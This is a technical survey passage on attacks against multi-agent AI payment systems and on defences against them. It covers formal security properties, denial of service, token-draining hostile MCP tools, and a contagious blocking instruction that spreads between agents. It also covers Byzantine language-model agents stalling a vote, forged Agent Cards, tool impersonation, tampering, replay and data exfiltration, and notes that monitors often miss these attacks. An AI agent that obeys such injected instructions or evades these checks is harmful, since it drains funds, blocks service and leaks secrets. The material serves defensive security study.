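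A user's local view is the history of events with everyone else's events deleted. An authority property is a safety property under which a history is acceptable if every user's local view of it looks acceptable, so every breach is visible to at least one user. A property is an availability property if each user's view can always be extended to one that fits the property. Pavlovic and Seidel prove that every property is the intersection of an authority property and an availability property.

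For an elevator, for example, authority means that it takes people only to floors they requested and may enter, and availability means that everyone with permission eventually reaches the floor they requested. These definitions also cover whom a system serves, which matters if a payment agent answers one buyer and ignores another.

The definitions are a poor fit for the company's central rule, "no payment without prior approval". Suppose the approver sees only its own approvals and the payment agent sees only its own payments. If the payment agent pays without approval, neither agent's view shows the violation, because each view could also have come from a history in which the approval came first. The rule is therefore a safety property but not an authority property. Read literally, the definitions even make it an availability property, since no local view ever conflicts with it. Pavlovic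 and Seidel acknowledge a similar limitation in an example about questions and answers, and look to authentication for a remedy. The payment agent needs a way to know that the approval it received came from the approver.

Their account of denial of service starts from conflicting aims. "Every order has an answer" and "some order is still open" can both be liveness requirements, because it is always possible to answer the open orders and to place another. A buyer who can keep placing orders can therefore prevent the payment agent from ever finishing.

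Contrary to the rule of thumb, Pavlovic and Seidel put integrity on the liveness side for data passing between users. They describe confidentiality as the absence of bad data flows and integrity as the presence of good ones. The classifications differ because integrity involves both rejecting forged data and accepting genuine data, and each classification emphasizes one of these. A payment agent that discards every message never accepts a forgery, so it has integrity in the usual sense, but no genuine approval gets through. Pavlovic and Seidel advise taking the three-goal scheme "with a grain of salt".

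They also call authenticity a hyperproperty because each participant sees only part of what happens and must consider many possible histories. However, their formula applies to one history at a time. It requires that whenever one party sends a challenge and receives the matching response, the other party received the challenge and sent the response in between. This is an ordinary safety property under Clarkson and Schneider's definitions.

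### Eight requirements in both schemes

The table classifies eight possible requirements for the company under both schemes. The last column names the attack by what it does to messages and answers.

| Requirement | Security goal | Formal class | Attack that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider ever holds the plain text of an order | Confidentiality | Safety | Safety attack |
| All orders produce the same gaps between messages, whatever the amount | Confidentiality | Hypersafety | Safety attack |
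| Any gap that occurs with one amount can occur with every other | Confidentiality | Hyperliveness | Safety attack |
| No payment without prior approval | Integrity | Safety | Safety attack |
| Every receipt with a wrong amount is eventually corrected | Integrity | Liveness | Liveness attack |
| Every order gets an answer within 60 seconds | Availability | Safety | Liveness attack |
| Every order eventually gets an answer | Availability | Liveness | Liveness attack |
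| The mean response time over all executions is at most 30 seconds | Availability | Hyperliveness | Liveness attack |

Exposing a message is a safety attack in the strict sense only in the first row. If the analyst's model records what the outsider holds, the execution enters a forbidden state when the outsider obtains the plain text, and nothing can undo that. Clarkson and Schneider classify access control, which requires every operation to respect the requester's rights, as a safety property for the same reason.

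The second and third rows use the term more loosely. In both, information reaches someone who should not have it, but no single execution contains a forbidden state. Two executions can prove the leak in the second row, but no finite number of executions can prove the leak in the third.

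## Attacks that prevent communication

The company promises every buyer an answer within 60 seconds. An attacker can make it break this promise by discarding an approval. The attacker can also cause the delay without touching any of the four messages, for example by keeping the payment agent busy with other work. Definitions of denial of service therefore start from how long users wait.

### Waiting longer than promised

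*A Formal Specification and Verification Method* (Yu and Gligor, 1988) gives an early general definition of denial of service. One group of authorised users denies service to another if it makes the service unavailable to that other group for longer than the intended and advertised waiting time. The definition therefore applies only to services that advertise a waiting time.

Most time-sharing systems of the 1980s stated no maximum waiting time and implied only that every request would succeed eventually. Yu and Gligor call this a finite waiting time and use it in their proofs. In practice, a stated maximum lets users always detect a denial of service. Each request starts a timer, set to the maximum waiting time plus the longest time that the service can take. If the payment agent promises to begin an order within 45 seconds and needs at most 15 more to complete it, the buyer's timer runs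 for 60. When it expires, the buyer knows that the answer is overdue. Jonathan Millen later added explicit time to the model, which allowed it to express maximum waiting times (Lafrance and Mullins, 2003, *An Information Flow Method to Detect Denial of Service Vulnerabilities*).

A service that works as designed can still keep users waiting if other users misuse it. Suppose two payment agents share an account, and each locks it while paying. If one never unlocks the account, the other waits forever, even though the lock works correctly. To prevent this, Yu and Gligor propose a user agreement, a set of constraints on how users call a service, such as "unlock the account after each payment". Some agreements must cover several services. For example, users can avoid deadlock by always acquiring resources in the same order.

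The service's fairness policy ensures that a user who has many opportunities to proceed eventually proceeds. Its simultaneity policy ensures that every user eventually gets all the opportunities it needs, as long as everyone keeps the agreement. Together with the agreement, these policies guarantee a finite wait. The company need not trust its agents to comply, because a separate program can check each call before it reaches the service.

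Yu and Gligor use "denial of service" more broadly than "liveness attack", since their term covers both liveness and safety failures. In a liveness failure, some users keep others from making progress for an arbitrarily long time, as when the payment agent never answers. In a safety failure, some users cause others to receive incorrect service, as when two orders interfere and a buyer receives the receipt for someone else's order. Most analysts today would call this second case a loss of integrity, and an attacker who causes it by altering a message has carried out a safety attack.

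### Staying safe by doing nothing

No designer can guarantee a response while a Dolev–Yao attacker controls the network, so Gärtner first considers guaranteeing only safety. Under this tentative definition, a system tolerates denial of service if it keeps all its safety properties during the attack. This requirement is useful because overload can crash a server or corrupt its data, but it is limited, since a payment agent that is switched off also meets it.

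Real systems under attack also configure a firewall to discard traffic from hostile machines, cut their own network connections or, as a last resort, shut down in a safe state. The attacker cannot prevent these steps, because they do not depend on messages from other agents.

Gärtner builds his repair on such steps. Let A(p) be the set of actions that process p can take on the basis of its local state alone. A property L is a self-controlled liveness property for p if and only if

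∀α ∈ Fin: ∃β: αβ ∈ L, and β consists only of actions from A(p)

Ordinary liveness allows any continuation β, while this definition allows only what p can do by itself. "The payment agent eventually marks every order as paid or refused" meets this definition because the agent can refuse an open order without hearing from the approver. "The buyer eventually receives an answer" does not, because the answer has to cross the network.

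A system tolerates denial of service for p if p maintains the safety properties and the largest self-controlled liveness property contained in the system's liveness requirement. Taken literally, this definition fails when the requirement is not itself self-controlled. If p can always reach a smaller property by its own actions, it can also reach any larger property that contains it, so such a requirement contains no self-controlled property. The idea still works if the designer lists the liveness requirements separately and keeps the ones that p can meet alone.

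The repaired definition excludes the switched-off payment agent but still allows one that refuses every order as soon as an attack begins. Such an agent is fail-closed, meaning it stops on silence or error, whereas a fail-open agent would still pay. Refusing is safe and keeps the agent's records in order, but it does little for a buyer who needs the goods.

### Dropping and delaying messages

The usual defence against lost messages is to send them again. Suppose half of all messages disappear at random. A request for approval and its reply then both get through one time in four. If the payment agent asks six times, ten seconds apart, it has about an 82% chance of receiving at least one reply. But an attacker who controls the only path between the two agents can discard all six requests, so the agents need a second path. Redundant paths help only if the attacker does not control all of them,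 as Lun and colleagues assume in *MIRROR*. That assumption fails if all the paths run through the same gateway.

Resending is also risky, because the payment agent may already have paid when the confirmation disappears. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a controller for tool-using agents that checks a trusted record, such as the bank's list of transactions, before it repeats an operation with an unknown outcome. If the record does not show whether the operation went through, the controller does not repeat it. This prevents a double payment, but an attacker who can hide both the confirmation and the record can leave the order unresolved.

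Delayed messages are harder to notice than lost ones. If each of the four messages in a purchase has its own 20-second timeout, an attacker can delay each message by 19 seconds without triggering a timeout, and the buyer then waits at least 76 seconds. A timer for the whole purchase, of the type that Yu and Gligor describe, detects this attack.

Clocks also make a weaker, conditional guarantee possible. Gärtner describes work by Flaviu Cristian and Christof Fetzer, who proposed guarantees of the form "if the network is stable for long enough, the system will act". They measured a local network and found that it was unstable for about 340 milliseconds at a time, with an average of 218 seconds between unstable periods. For ordinary faults, such a guarantee is nearly as good as an unconditional one. But an attacker can choose when the network is unstable and for how long, so the measurements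 can't be used to predict how often the condition will hold during an attack.

### Flooding and the cost of each step

In a flood, the attacker sends many messages of its own instead of interfering with the agents' messages. The best-known example is the SYN flood, which attackers have used since 1996 against TCP, the protocol that opens most internet connections. A normal connection begins with a short request called a SYN. The server stores some data about the request, replies, and waits for the other side to confirm. The attacker sends requests with false return addresses and never confirms, so the server runs out of room for unfinished connections and turns legitimate users away.

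Lafrance and Mullins list the steps that use each side's resources. The attacker has to invent an address, create a request and send it. The server has to reserve memory, prepare an acknowledgement, create its own request and send both. If the server uses far more resources than the attacker, the protocol has a flaw that the attacker can exploit repeatedly.

User agreements do not help here, because the server does not yet know who is contacting it. If the server requires a digital signature on the first message, an attacker can exhaust it by sending bogus signatures for it to check. *A Formal Framework and Evaluation Method for Network Denial of Service* (Meadows, 1999) describes the usual compromise, which is to begin with weak authentication that takes little computation and require strong authentication later. The Photuris protocol, for example, begins with an exchange of cookies, which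 take far less work to check than signatures. Each side computes a number from the two parties' names and a local secret, sends it, and requires it in every later message. An attacker using a false return address never receives the cookie and so cannot repeat it.

Meadows turns this practice into a method for evaluating any protocol. The analyst lists every operation that each side performs, in order, and assigns each a cost. For a message with checks V₁, V₂, …, the cost of reaching the outcome of check Vⱼ is

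cost(V₁) + cost(V₂) + … + cost(Vⱼ)

A second sum, for accepting the message, includes the receiver's earlier work in the protocol and the work of preparing its reply. The analyst then compares each amount of work with the abilities an attacker would need to make the receiver do it. A designer might accept a large amount of work if only an attacker who can break encryption could cause it, but not if anyone who can send a message could. Meadows calls the acceptable pairs of work and abilities the tolerance relation. Finally, the analyst checks that the protocol stops whenever an attacker without the required abilities has interfered.

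Meadows applied the method to the Station-to-Station protocol, with which two parties agree on a secret key. On receiving the first message, the responder performs a computationally intensive calculation and signs the result, although anyone could have sent that message. In the later messages, the receiver checks little more than a name before verifying a signature, which also takes a lot of computation. The protocol's designers wanted to save messages and were not trying to prevent denial of service. She suggests adding cookies, or repeating both sides' public values in the later messages so that the receiver has something quick to check first.

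The same analysis applies to an agent whose slow step is a call to a language model. Suppose the payment agent gives every incoming order and invoice to a model, which takes 5 seconds to read each one. An attacker needs 0.1 milliseconds to produce a bogus order, so the agent spends 50,000 times as long on it as the attacker did. If the agent can run ten model calls at once, it handles two orders per second. If the attacker sends 20 per second, the queue grows by 18 every second. A genuine order that arrives seven seconds into the flood has 126 orders ahead of it and waits 63 seconds before the model starts to read it.

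The agent can protect itself by performing three cheaper checks before it calls the model. The times are again invented for illustration.

| Check | Time for this check | Total so far | What a sender needs to pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie | 0.01 ms | 0.01 ms | The ability to receive messages at the address it gives |
| Signature | 0.1 ms | 0.11 ms | A registered buyer's key |
| Supplier and order number | 5 ms | 5.11 ms | A registered key, a known supplier and an unused order number |
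| Model reads the invoice | 5,000 ms | 5,005.11 ms | An invoice that the model accepts |

An attacker with a false address now takes up 0.01 milliseconds of the agent's time per order, a tenth of the time the attacker uses. An attacker with a real address but no key takes up 0.11 milliseconds, about as much as the attacker uses. Signature checks, which Meadows treated as computationally demanding, take little computation compared with a model call. Strong authentication at the start therefore seems more worthwhile for agents than it was for the servers of 1999.

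These checks do not stop a registered buyer, or someone who has stolen a buyer's key, from sending orders that reach the model, so the company also needs quotas. Yu and Gligor write that one user most often becomes harmfully dependent on another because quotas are missing, circumvented or badly handled. If each buyer may send six orders per minute, one hostile buyer can take up only a twentieth of the agent's capacity of 120, but an attacker with twenty keys can still take all of it. A lower quota would require the attacker to obtain more keys, but it would also obstruct honest buyers on busy days. Quotas can also open a hidden channel between users, since one may be able to notice when another has used up a shared allowance.

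### Exhausting tokens and money

Providers of language models charge by the token (a piece of text roughly as long as a short word) for the text that a model reads and writes. *Clawdrain* (2026) recounts that early attacks tried to make a single model call as long as possible, for example by hiding difficult decoy problems in a document so that the model would work on them. Limiting the length of each call limits the damage from such an attack. Attackers can do more damage by making an agent call a tool repeatedly.

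Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested an attack in which a hostile MCP server offers a genuine tool. The server eventually returns the correct result, but first leads the agent through several calls that look like required steps, each of which makes the model write a long, useless text. They compared this server with an honest one on 464 queries, using six models. The attack increased the number of tokens the models wrote by a factor of 65 to 658. In the most extreme case, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per query instead of 87. Most tasks still succeeded. For example, Llama 3.3 70B completed 96.2% of one set of tasks under attack, compared with 98.1% without it.

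The buyer in such a case receives a correct answer, so a monitor that checks only answers will miss the attack. Monitors that examined the whole exchange detected less than 3% of the attacks. If the answer also arrives on time, the harm is financial and the attack is not yet a liveness attack. But the agents in the experiment shared hardware with other work, and the attack cut the speed of that work by about half. An attacker can therefore make an unrelated buyer miss a deadline without exchanging messages with that buyer's agents.

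Part of the cost comes from the way in which agents remember. At each step, the model typically rereads the whole conversation, including all earlier tool results, and the provider charges for it again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for this. If the initial prompt has P tokens and every tool result has T, the total input over N calls is

N·P + (N(N − 1)/2)·T

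Suppose an ordinary purchase takes ten calls, with a prompt of 2,000 tokens and results of 500 tokens each. The model reads 42,500 tokens in total. If a hostile tool returns 5,000 tokens each time and keeps the agent going for 40 calls, the model reads 3,980,000 tokens, about 94 times as many. At 3 dollars per million tokens, the cost rises from 13 cents to nearly 12 dollars.

Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions with models from six families. In the worst session, the total input was 14,293 times as large as the input of the first call. This ratio exaggerates the financial damage, because the total input of an ordinary session is also far larger than the input of its first call. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive harmless session. The danger to a company therefore depends on how many sessions an attacker can affect. Amplification may be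 lower in realistic deployments. Zhang and colleagues cite a factor of six to seven for *Clawdrain*, which used a malicious add-on for the agent program OpenClaw. The factors in *Beyond Max Tokens* come from a simulator, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the simulator explains the gap.

An obvious defence is a spending limit. With a budget of 500,000 tokens per order, an ordinary purchase would use less than a tenth of the allowance, while the payment agent in an attacked order would stop before the hostile tool's fifteenth call, without giving an answer. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the budget turns an attack on the company's money into an attack on its availability. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found that most models still completed costly attacked tasks under tight limits, because the attack used as much of the allowance as possible.

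Deleting old tool results would prevent the repeated charges, but agents often need those results later. On twelve tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with deleted histories succeeded only twice. When fixed rules shortened the histories instead, agents succeeded ten times with one provider's model and eleven times with another's. Zhang and colleagues combined such shortening with limits on prompt size, prompt growth, repeated calls and total cost. The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks in replay, but recorded attacks cannot adapt to a defence. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker can stay below fixed limits by spreading growth over many turns.

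Few developers seem to have adopted even simple safeguards. Zhang and colleagues examined the full code of 95 randomly chosen public projects for MCP servers and connections. Only 17 contained any of the safeguards they looked for, and only one limited cost.

Retries need particular care, because a hostile tool can return one error after another and give the agent a reason to try again each time. An agent that gives up at the first error avoids this trap but loses the work it has already done. Chen and colleagues' controller takes a middle course:

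1. It divides the task into subtasks and gives each a token budget once, based on what harmless runs have needed. Restarting or renaming a subtask does not renew its budget.
2. Before each model call, it reserves enough tokens for the whole input and the longest permitted answer. Afterwards it returns what the model did not use.
3. If a subtask fails or runs out of tokens, it may draw on a recovery pool that all subtasks share. Nothing refills the pool, and the number of recovery attempts has a fixed limit.

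With an overall limit of 1,000,000 tokens, 10% of it reserved for recovery, even an endless series of errors cannot use more than that limit. This guarantee covers only token use, and it holds only if the attacker has not compromised the controller and the token counts are accurate. Chen and colleagues do not promise that an interrupted task will finish, so an attacker who can use up both the budget and the recovery pool can still prevent an answer.

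### A blocking message that spreads

The attacks on tokens affect one agent at a time. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a "contagious recursive blocking attack", which spreads from agent to agent. The attacker gives one agent an instruction that makes it keep returning to the instruction instead of doing its work, and pass the instruction on to every agent it can contact. Each recipient then does the same, which results in a livelock. In theory, the attack eventually blocks every agent that a chain of contacts connects to the first.

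Zhou, Li and colleagues tested the attack on two multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, with four commercial models. They ran ten trials for each setting, starting from a randomly chosen agent, and measured the share of agents that ended up blocked. For comparison, they injected a simpler command for agents to repeat their last action and ask others to do the same.

In the first experiments, every agent could see every message. With ten agents running GPT-4o mini, *CORBA* blocked 79% of them in AutoGen and 92% in Camel, while the simpler command blocked 52% and 64%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, *CORBA* blocked only 30% and 36%, slightly less than the simpler command. The contagious design did not consistently help in these experiments. Over all 24 combinations of framework, model and group size, *CORBA* did better than the simpler command in 14, worse in eight and equally well in two.

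The attack's advantage over the simpler command was clearer when agents could contact only some of the others. The researchers arranged the agents in chains, rings, trees, stars and random networks, and the attack blocked more of them than the simpler command did in every arrangement and with every model. Its success rate ranged from 57% to 98%. It peaked fastest, after about four turns, in stars, where one central agent is in contact with all the others. In a further test, six agents conversed freely, and the attack blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns.

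Standard filters did not detect the attack reliably. A monitoring model that checked the agents' messages for dangerous content caught it less than a quarter of the time, presumably because repeating an instruction is neither violent nor illegal. A filter for unusual wording also had little to detect, since the text was statistically almost the same as normal conversation.

A monitor could instead look for repetition, but it may stop an agent that is legitimately resending a lost message. A company could also limit the number of turns, which ends the waste but does not produce the missing answer. Restricting which agents can contact each other protects an agent only if no chain of contacts connects it to the agent where the attack starts. In the purchase, the payment agent has to communicate with both the buyer and the approver, so an instruction that starts with any of the three can reach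 the other two.

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may resist such instructions better. The experiments also measured whether agents were blocked, but not whether a group failed to complete a specific job. A group might finish its job with some members blocked, or fail because one essential member is blocked.

### Stalling by a member of the group

A Byzantine agent that is the only approver can prevent a decision by staying silent, without flooding or infecting anyone. With several approvers, the others can decide without it, and a timeout lets them stop waiting. But they can't distinguish a hostile approver that stays silent from an honest one whose messages an attacker is delaying. If the group excludes members who miss their deadlines, the attacker can get honest approvers excluded by delaying their messages. A member may also be able to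 prevent a decision by repeatedly objecting, and it is difficult to exclude because it answers on time.

Berdoz and colleagues studied this type of disruption by having groups of small language models try to agree on a number. Each honest agent began with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, all agents proposed a number with a reason, saw everyone's proposals, and then voted on whether to stop. The run ended when two thirds of all agents had voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without a decision. Agreement was valid if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another.

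Without attackers, Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in only 15.8%, which gives the average of 41.6% over all 600 runs. Larger groups did worse, with 33.3% for 16 agents compared with 46.6% for four. Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when its instructions did not mention that some agents might be malicious. When they did, the rate fell to 59.1% and agreement took twice as long, even though no malicious agents were present. An attacker might therefore be able to slow a group down just by making its members suspicious, although the experiment tested only warnings in the original instructions and not rumours spread by a member.

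Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs for each group size. Even one Byzantine agent greatly reduced the rate of valid agreement. Most failures were runs that reached round 50 without a decision, and the groups rarely stopped with an invalid result. The researchers conclude that the attackers mainly harmed liveness and seldom corrupted the agreed value.

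Several features of the experiment favoured this outcome. The attackers were instructed to prevent agreement, not to bring about a particular wrong value. They would win if the game stopped while honest agents held different numbers, or if time ran out, and they were told that voting to continue was usually the best choice. Stopping the game required votes from two thirds of all agents, including the attackers. If no attacker voted to stop, six of the eight honest agents had to do so when there was one attacker, and seven when there were two. With three or four attackers, all eight had to, so a single hesitant honest agent was enough to keep the game going.

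The attackers also could not equivocate, the classical way to lead honest members to different decisions, and this probably reduced the number of invalid results. They could not drop messages either, which removed another way to stall, so the restrictions did not all favour one outcome. Honest groups of the same models also often ran out of time, so some of the stalls with attackers present would probably have occurred without them.

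The scoring could also hide successful manipulation. Suppose one honest agent starts with 12 and another with 45, and an attacker persuades the whole group to choose 45. The result counts as valid because an honest agent had proposed it. This is reasonable when the number does not matter. But if the numbers were prices in dollars and the attacker worked for the supplier, the buyer would overpay by $33 and the run would still count as a success.

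## Attacks that forge, alter or expose messages

To make the payment agent send 5,000 dollars to the wrong account, an attacker has to get a false or altered message accepted. Cryptography blocks most direct ways of doing this if the agents perform the checks. It offers much less protection against an attacker who persuades an honest agent to write and sign the wrong message.

### Forged approvals

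A forged approval breaks the rule "no payment without prior approval" once the payment agent acts on it. The standard defence is a digital signature. The approver keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. To sign an approval, it computes a hash of the message (a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes) and combines the hash with the private key. The payment agent then uses the public key to check that the signature was made from this message with the approver's private key.

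A signature on just the word "approved" would offer little protection, because the attacker could attach it to any order. A safer approval has several fields. The signature covers all of them, and the payment agent checks each one.

| Signed field | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Hash of the complete order | Using the approval for another supplier, account or amount |
| Name of the payment agent | Presenting the approval to a different payment agent |
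| Nonce, a number that the approver uses only once | Using the same approval twice |
| Expiry time | Holding the approval back and using it much later |

The payment agent also has to know that the public key belongs to the approver. It usually relies on a certificate, which is a statement signed by a trusted party that links a name to a key. An attacker who can trick or control that party can register its own key under the approver's name, and the payment agent will then accept its forgeries. A signature also doesn't help if the attacker has stolen the approver's private key.

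Both ends of a connection need this protection. In mutual authentication, each agent sends the other a fresh random challenge and checks the signed reply. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, normally authenticates only the server, so the buyer could verify that it had reached the payment agent, but the payment agent could not verify who was placing the order. Mutual TLS requires a certificate from both agents.

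### False Agent Cards

An attacker does not need to forge a signature if it can get the buyer to contact the wrong agent. Suppose the attacker publishes an Agent Card that closely resembles the payment agent's but contains the attacker's network address. If the buyer picks this card, it may set up an authenticated connection to the attacker and send the order there.

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could avoid this mistake. It showed each model one genuine card and ten imitations, and counted every choice of an imitation as a successful attack. These attacks succeeded about 82% of the time on average across the models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random choice would have picked an imitation 91% of the time, so the models did only slightly better than chance. This isn't surprising, since an imitation can copy nearly everything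 a reader could use to judge it.

A buyer can better verify an Agent Card if it is signed. A2A has supported signatures on the cards since version 0.3, released in July 2025, but does not require them. Anbiaee and colleagues still describe the cards as unsigned, which is true of any deployment that doesn't sign them. The buyer must also know in advance whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign its own card.

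Even a genuine card may misdescribe the agent behind it. A payment agent could advertise payments and carry them out correctly while secretly copying every order to a competitor. Li and colleagues added one agent with hidden functions to a system built from A2A's official sample software, and the system did not detect it. The system's score on ordinary financial tasks fell from 0.962 to 0.749, with similar drops in travel and healthcare. They recommend attestation, or verifiable evidence of what an agent can do. For an agent built on a language model, such evidence might show which program is running, but it could not show in advance how the model will respond to every message.

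### Two tools with the same name

The payment agent might use an MCP tool to instruct the bank. If an attacker's server offers a tool with the same name, the payment agent may call that one instead. The call breaks confidentiality by giving the attacker the supplier's account number, and the attacker can also break integrity by returning a receipt for a payment that never took place.

Anbiaee and colleagues measured this with real MCP software (version 1.25.0), connecting a client to a genuine payment server and a hostile one. The attacker needed only to have its server listed alongside the genuine one, and could not intercept traffic, break cryptography or take over the other machines. The researchers gave the client different rules for choosing between the two tools and ran 100 trials under each condition.

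| How the client chose | Condition | Calls to the wrong server |
|---|---|---|
| First tool in the list | Genuine server listed first | 0 of 100 |
| First tool in the list | Attacker's server listed first | 100 of 100 |
| Best description for the task | Genuine tool had the more convincing description | 0 of 100 |
| Best description for the task | Attacker's tool had the more convincing description | 100 of 100 |
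| Best description, ties broken at random | Identical descriptions | 52 of 100 |

The results were the same whether the list was a fixed configuration or a registry. The numbers follow almost directly from the rules, and 52 out of 100 is about what a coin toss would give. The experiment therefore shows that the mistake can happen in running software, but not how often it happens in practice, which depends on how real clients choose.

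These errors occurred because the client had no rule tying the tool's name to a provider. Signed messages would not have prevented them, because the hostile server did not impersonate the other one. Anbiaee and colleagues propose making the provider part of the tool's identity and proving it with a certificate. They tested a version of MCP that predates the July 2026 revision, so clients built on the newer protocol need their own test. In the meantime, a company can protect itself by configuring its payment agent to accept the payment tool from only one named server.

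### Changed messages

Suppose the attacker changes the account number in the buyer's order before it reaches the payment agent. The approver sees a familiar supplier and a reasonable amount and approves the order, so the payment agent pays the attacker. "No payment without prior approval" still holds, because the approver approved exactly what the payment agent paid. The attack violates a different safety property, "the payment agent pays only the account the buyer specified".

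The buyer can prevent this by signing the order, since changing even one digit invalidates the signature. TLS alone leaves messages unprotected at any gateway that decrypts and re-encrypts them, because it secures each connection separately. The payment agent must also refuse unsigned orders. If it checks signatures only when they are present, the attacker can remove the signature and replace the account number.

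Many research systems have no such protection, and their designers rely on the agents to notice anything suspicious. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on such systems in simulated groups, typically of three agents. The attacker controlled some of the links and could rewrite messages over several rounds, but could not touch the agents. The researchers trained a small language model to plan changes that kept each message close to the original in meaning and wording. It could skip a round if interfering seemed too risky. A larger language model inspected all the messages for signs of tampering.

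The attack succeeded in 71.8% to 95.3% of cases, depending on the task and on how the agents were connected. Its stealth score, which reflects how often the inspecting model raised no objection, ranged from 67.5% to 82.6%. An earlier attack that used more obvious persuasion scored 29.6% to 48.5% for stealth. Training greatly increased the attacker's success rate, for example from 34.7% to 74.6% on programming problems.

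The attacker chose its own goal for each task, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if that goal appeared in the group's final output. An attacker with a fixed goal, such as diverting a payment to a particular account, might succeed less often. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. Still, the results are a good argument for signatures, because small, plausible changes are hard for a reader to notice but a signature check detects them as easily as large ones. The check would have stopped this attacker as long as the sender signed each message, the recipient verified it and the attacker controlled neither of them.

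### Replayed and reordered messages

A signature does not show whether a message is new. An attacker can record a genuine approval and send it again, and both copies will pass the signature check. If the payment agent treats the second copy as a new approval, it pays twice. This violates the safety property "each approval leads to at most one payment".

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) examined the problem in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025. AP2 uses signed authorisations called mandates. The version studied required a verifier to check a mandate's signature and expiry time, but not whether somebody had already used it. Agents often repeat requests after an error, so a mandate could be used twice even without an attacker.

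Their proposed verifier sits in front of the merchant and the payment company, and performs four checks:

1. The signature is valid.
2. The mandate has not expired.
3. The mandate belongs to this transaction. The verifier computes SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope), where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means joining the items together, and compares the result with the hash inside the signed mandate.
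4. Nobody has used the mandate's nonce before. The verifier looks up the nonce and records it in a single step, so that two copies arriving together cannot both pass.

The last two checks stop different attacks. Only the nonce check catches a repeated payment to the same merchant, because the transaction details still match. If the attacker instead takes an unused mandate to another merchant, the nonce is new, so only the check on transaction details catches the misuse.

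In a simulation, the verifier stopped every attack and a baseline without the last two checks stopped none. The baseline was bound to fail because every attack used a genuine, unexpired mandate. The more informative result is the overhead, about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests per second. The verifier can delete a nonce once the mandate has expired, so with a five-minute window it would have to store about three million nonces at that rate. AP2's next version, released in April 2026, added its own defences against replay.

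Nonces leave some practical problems. If the company runs two copies of the payment agent with separate records, an attacker can use the same approval once with each. And if an agent crashes after recording the nonce but before paying, it will reject a legitimate retry. It therefore has to check the bank's records, as it would after a lost confirmation.

Reordering requires a further check. Suppose the approver approves an order, notices a mistake and sends a withdrawal. The attacker delivers the withdrawal first and the approval second. Both messages are genuine and new, but a payment agent that acts on the last message it received will pay. If the approver numbers its messages, the payment agent can ignore an approval that is older than the withdrawal. Numbering does not help if the withdrawal never arrives, because the payment agent receives no later message that would show one is missing.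 A short expiry time on approvals limits how long the attacker can exploit a withdrawn approval.

### Exposed messages

An attacker who copies an unencrypted order in transit violates the property that no outsider ever holds the plain text of an order. The buyer can prevent this by encrypting the order so that only the payment agent can read it. This depends on authenticating the payment agent's public key, because if the attacker has passed off its own key as the payment agent's, the buyer will encrypt the order in a form the attacker can read.

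As with alteration, TLS does not stop a hostile gateway from reading messages, while encryption from agent to agent does. But a gateway that cannot read messages also cannot scan them for hidden instructions, so the company has to scan them at the receiving agent.

Encryption still leaves the pattern of traffic visible. If the payment agent contacts the bank right after hearing from the approver, an observer can guess that the approver said yes. If it never contacts the bank, the answer was probably no. To hide this, the company could send the bank a dummy message after each refusal, make all messages the same length and send them on a fixed schedule. These measures use extra bandwidth and slow down purchases, and an observer could still tell that the company deals with that bank.

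The agents also hold the messages in plain text. Lan and colleagues note that an attacker might collect valid mandates from debugging logs and replay them. An attacker may also get an agent to fetch secrets for them. For example, an order might include an "invoice" link that actually points to the company's internal accounts. The payment agent opens the link with its own access rights and returns the contents to the attacker over a properly encrypted connection.

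Li and colleagues tried this type of attack on A2A's official sample software, using a planted marker to detect leaks. The attack succeeded in every trial. When they added NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a filter for requests to language models, the success rate fell to between 23% and 48%, depending on the field of work. A fixed list of addresses the agent may open seems more dependable than a filter that must recognise bad requests, although it does not protect secrets stored at the permitted addresses.

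### Tests of CORAL, ACP and A2A

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compared three protocols for weaknesses of all these kinds. In CORAL, agents communicate through a central server and can pay each other on a blockchain. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) is simpler and uses ordinary web requests. Like A2A, it was being developed under the Linux Foundation.

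The three sets of results are not equally strong. For CORAL, the researchers attacked the official server software. For ACP, they wrote a simulation of a holiday-booking service and left out some signature checks to imitate a careless deployment. Each experiment had 50 trials. The researchers rated A2A from earlier publications, without testing it.

| | CORAL (running software) | ACP (simulation) | A2A (literature) |
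|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Failed in all trials | Some impersonation succeeded | Rated vulnerable |
| Tampering and replay | Blocked in all trials | Succeeded | Rated vulnerable |
| Isolation and leakage | No leaks between sessions | Invented passport numbers leaked | Rated vulnerable |

CORAL's server did not check identity properly. It accepted a listener who knew a session's identifier but gave the wrong secret key, and it accepted an invented agent name that did not belong to the session. In the company example, an outsider with the session identifier could listen to the buyer, the payment agent and the approver.

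These failures make CORAL's good results less reassuring. The server kept separate sessions apart, but an attacker who can join a session doesn't need to break that separation. The server also rejected altered and replayed messages because they did not come through an open, registered connection. An attacker who first opens a connection under a false name might get past this defence too, but Louck and colleagues left that combination for later work. They also tested tampering only by sending forged requests to the server, not by changing messages on a live connection.

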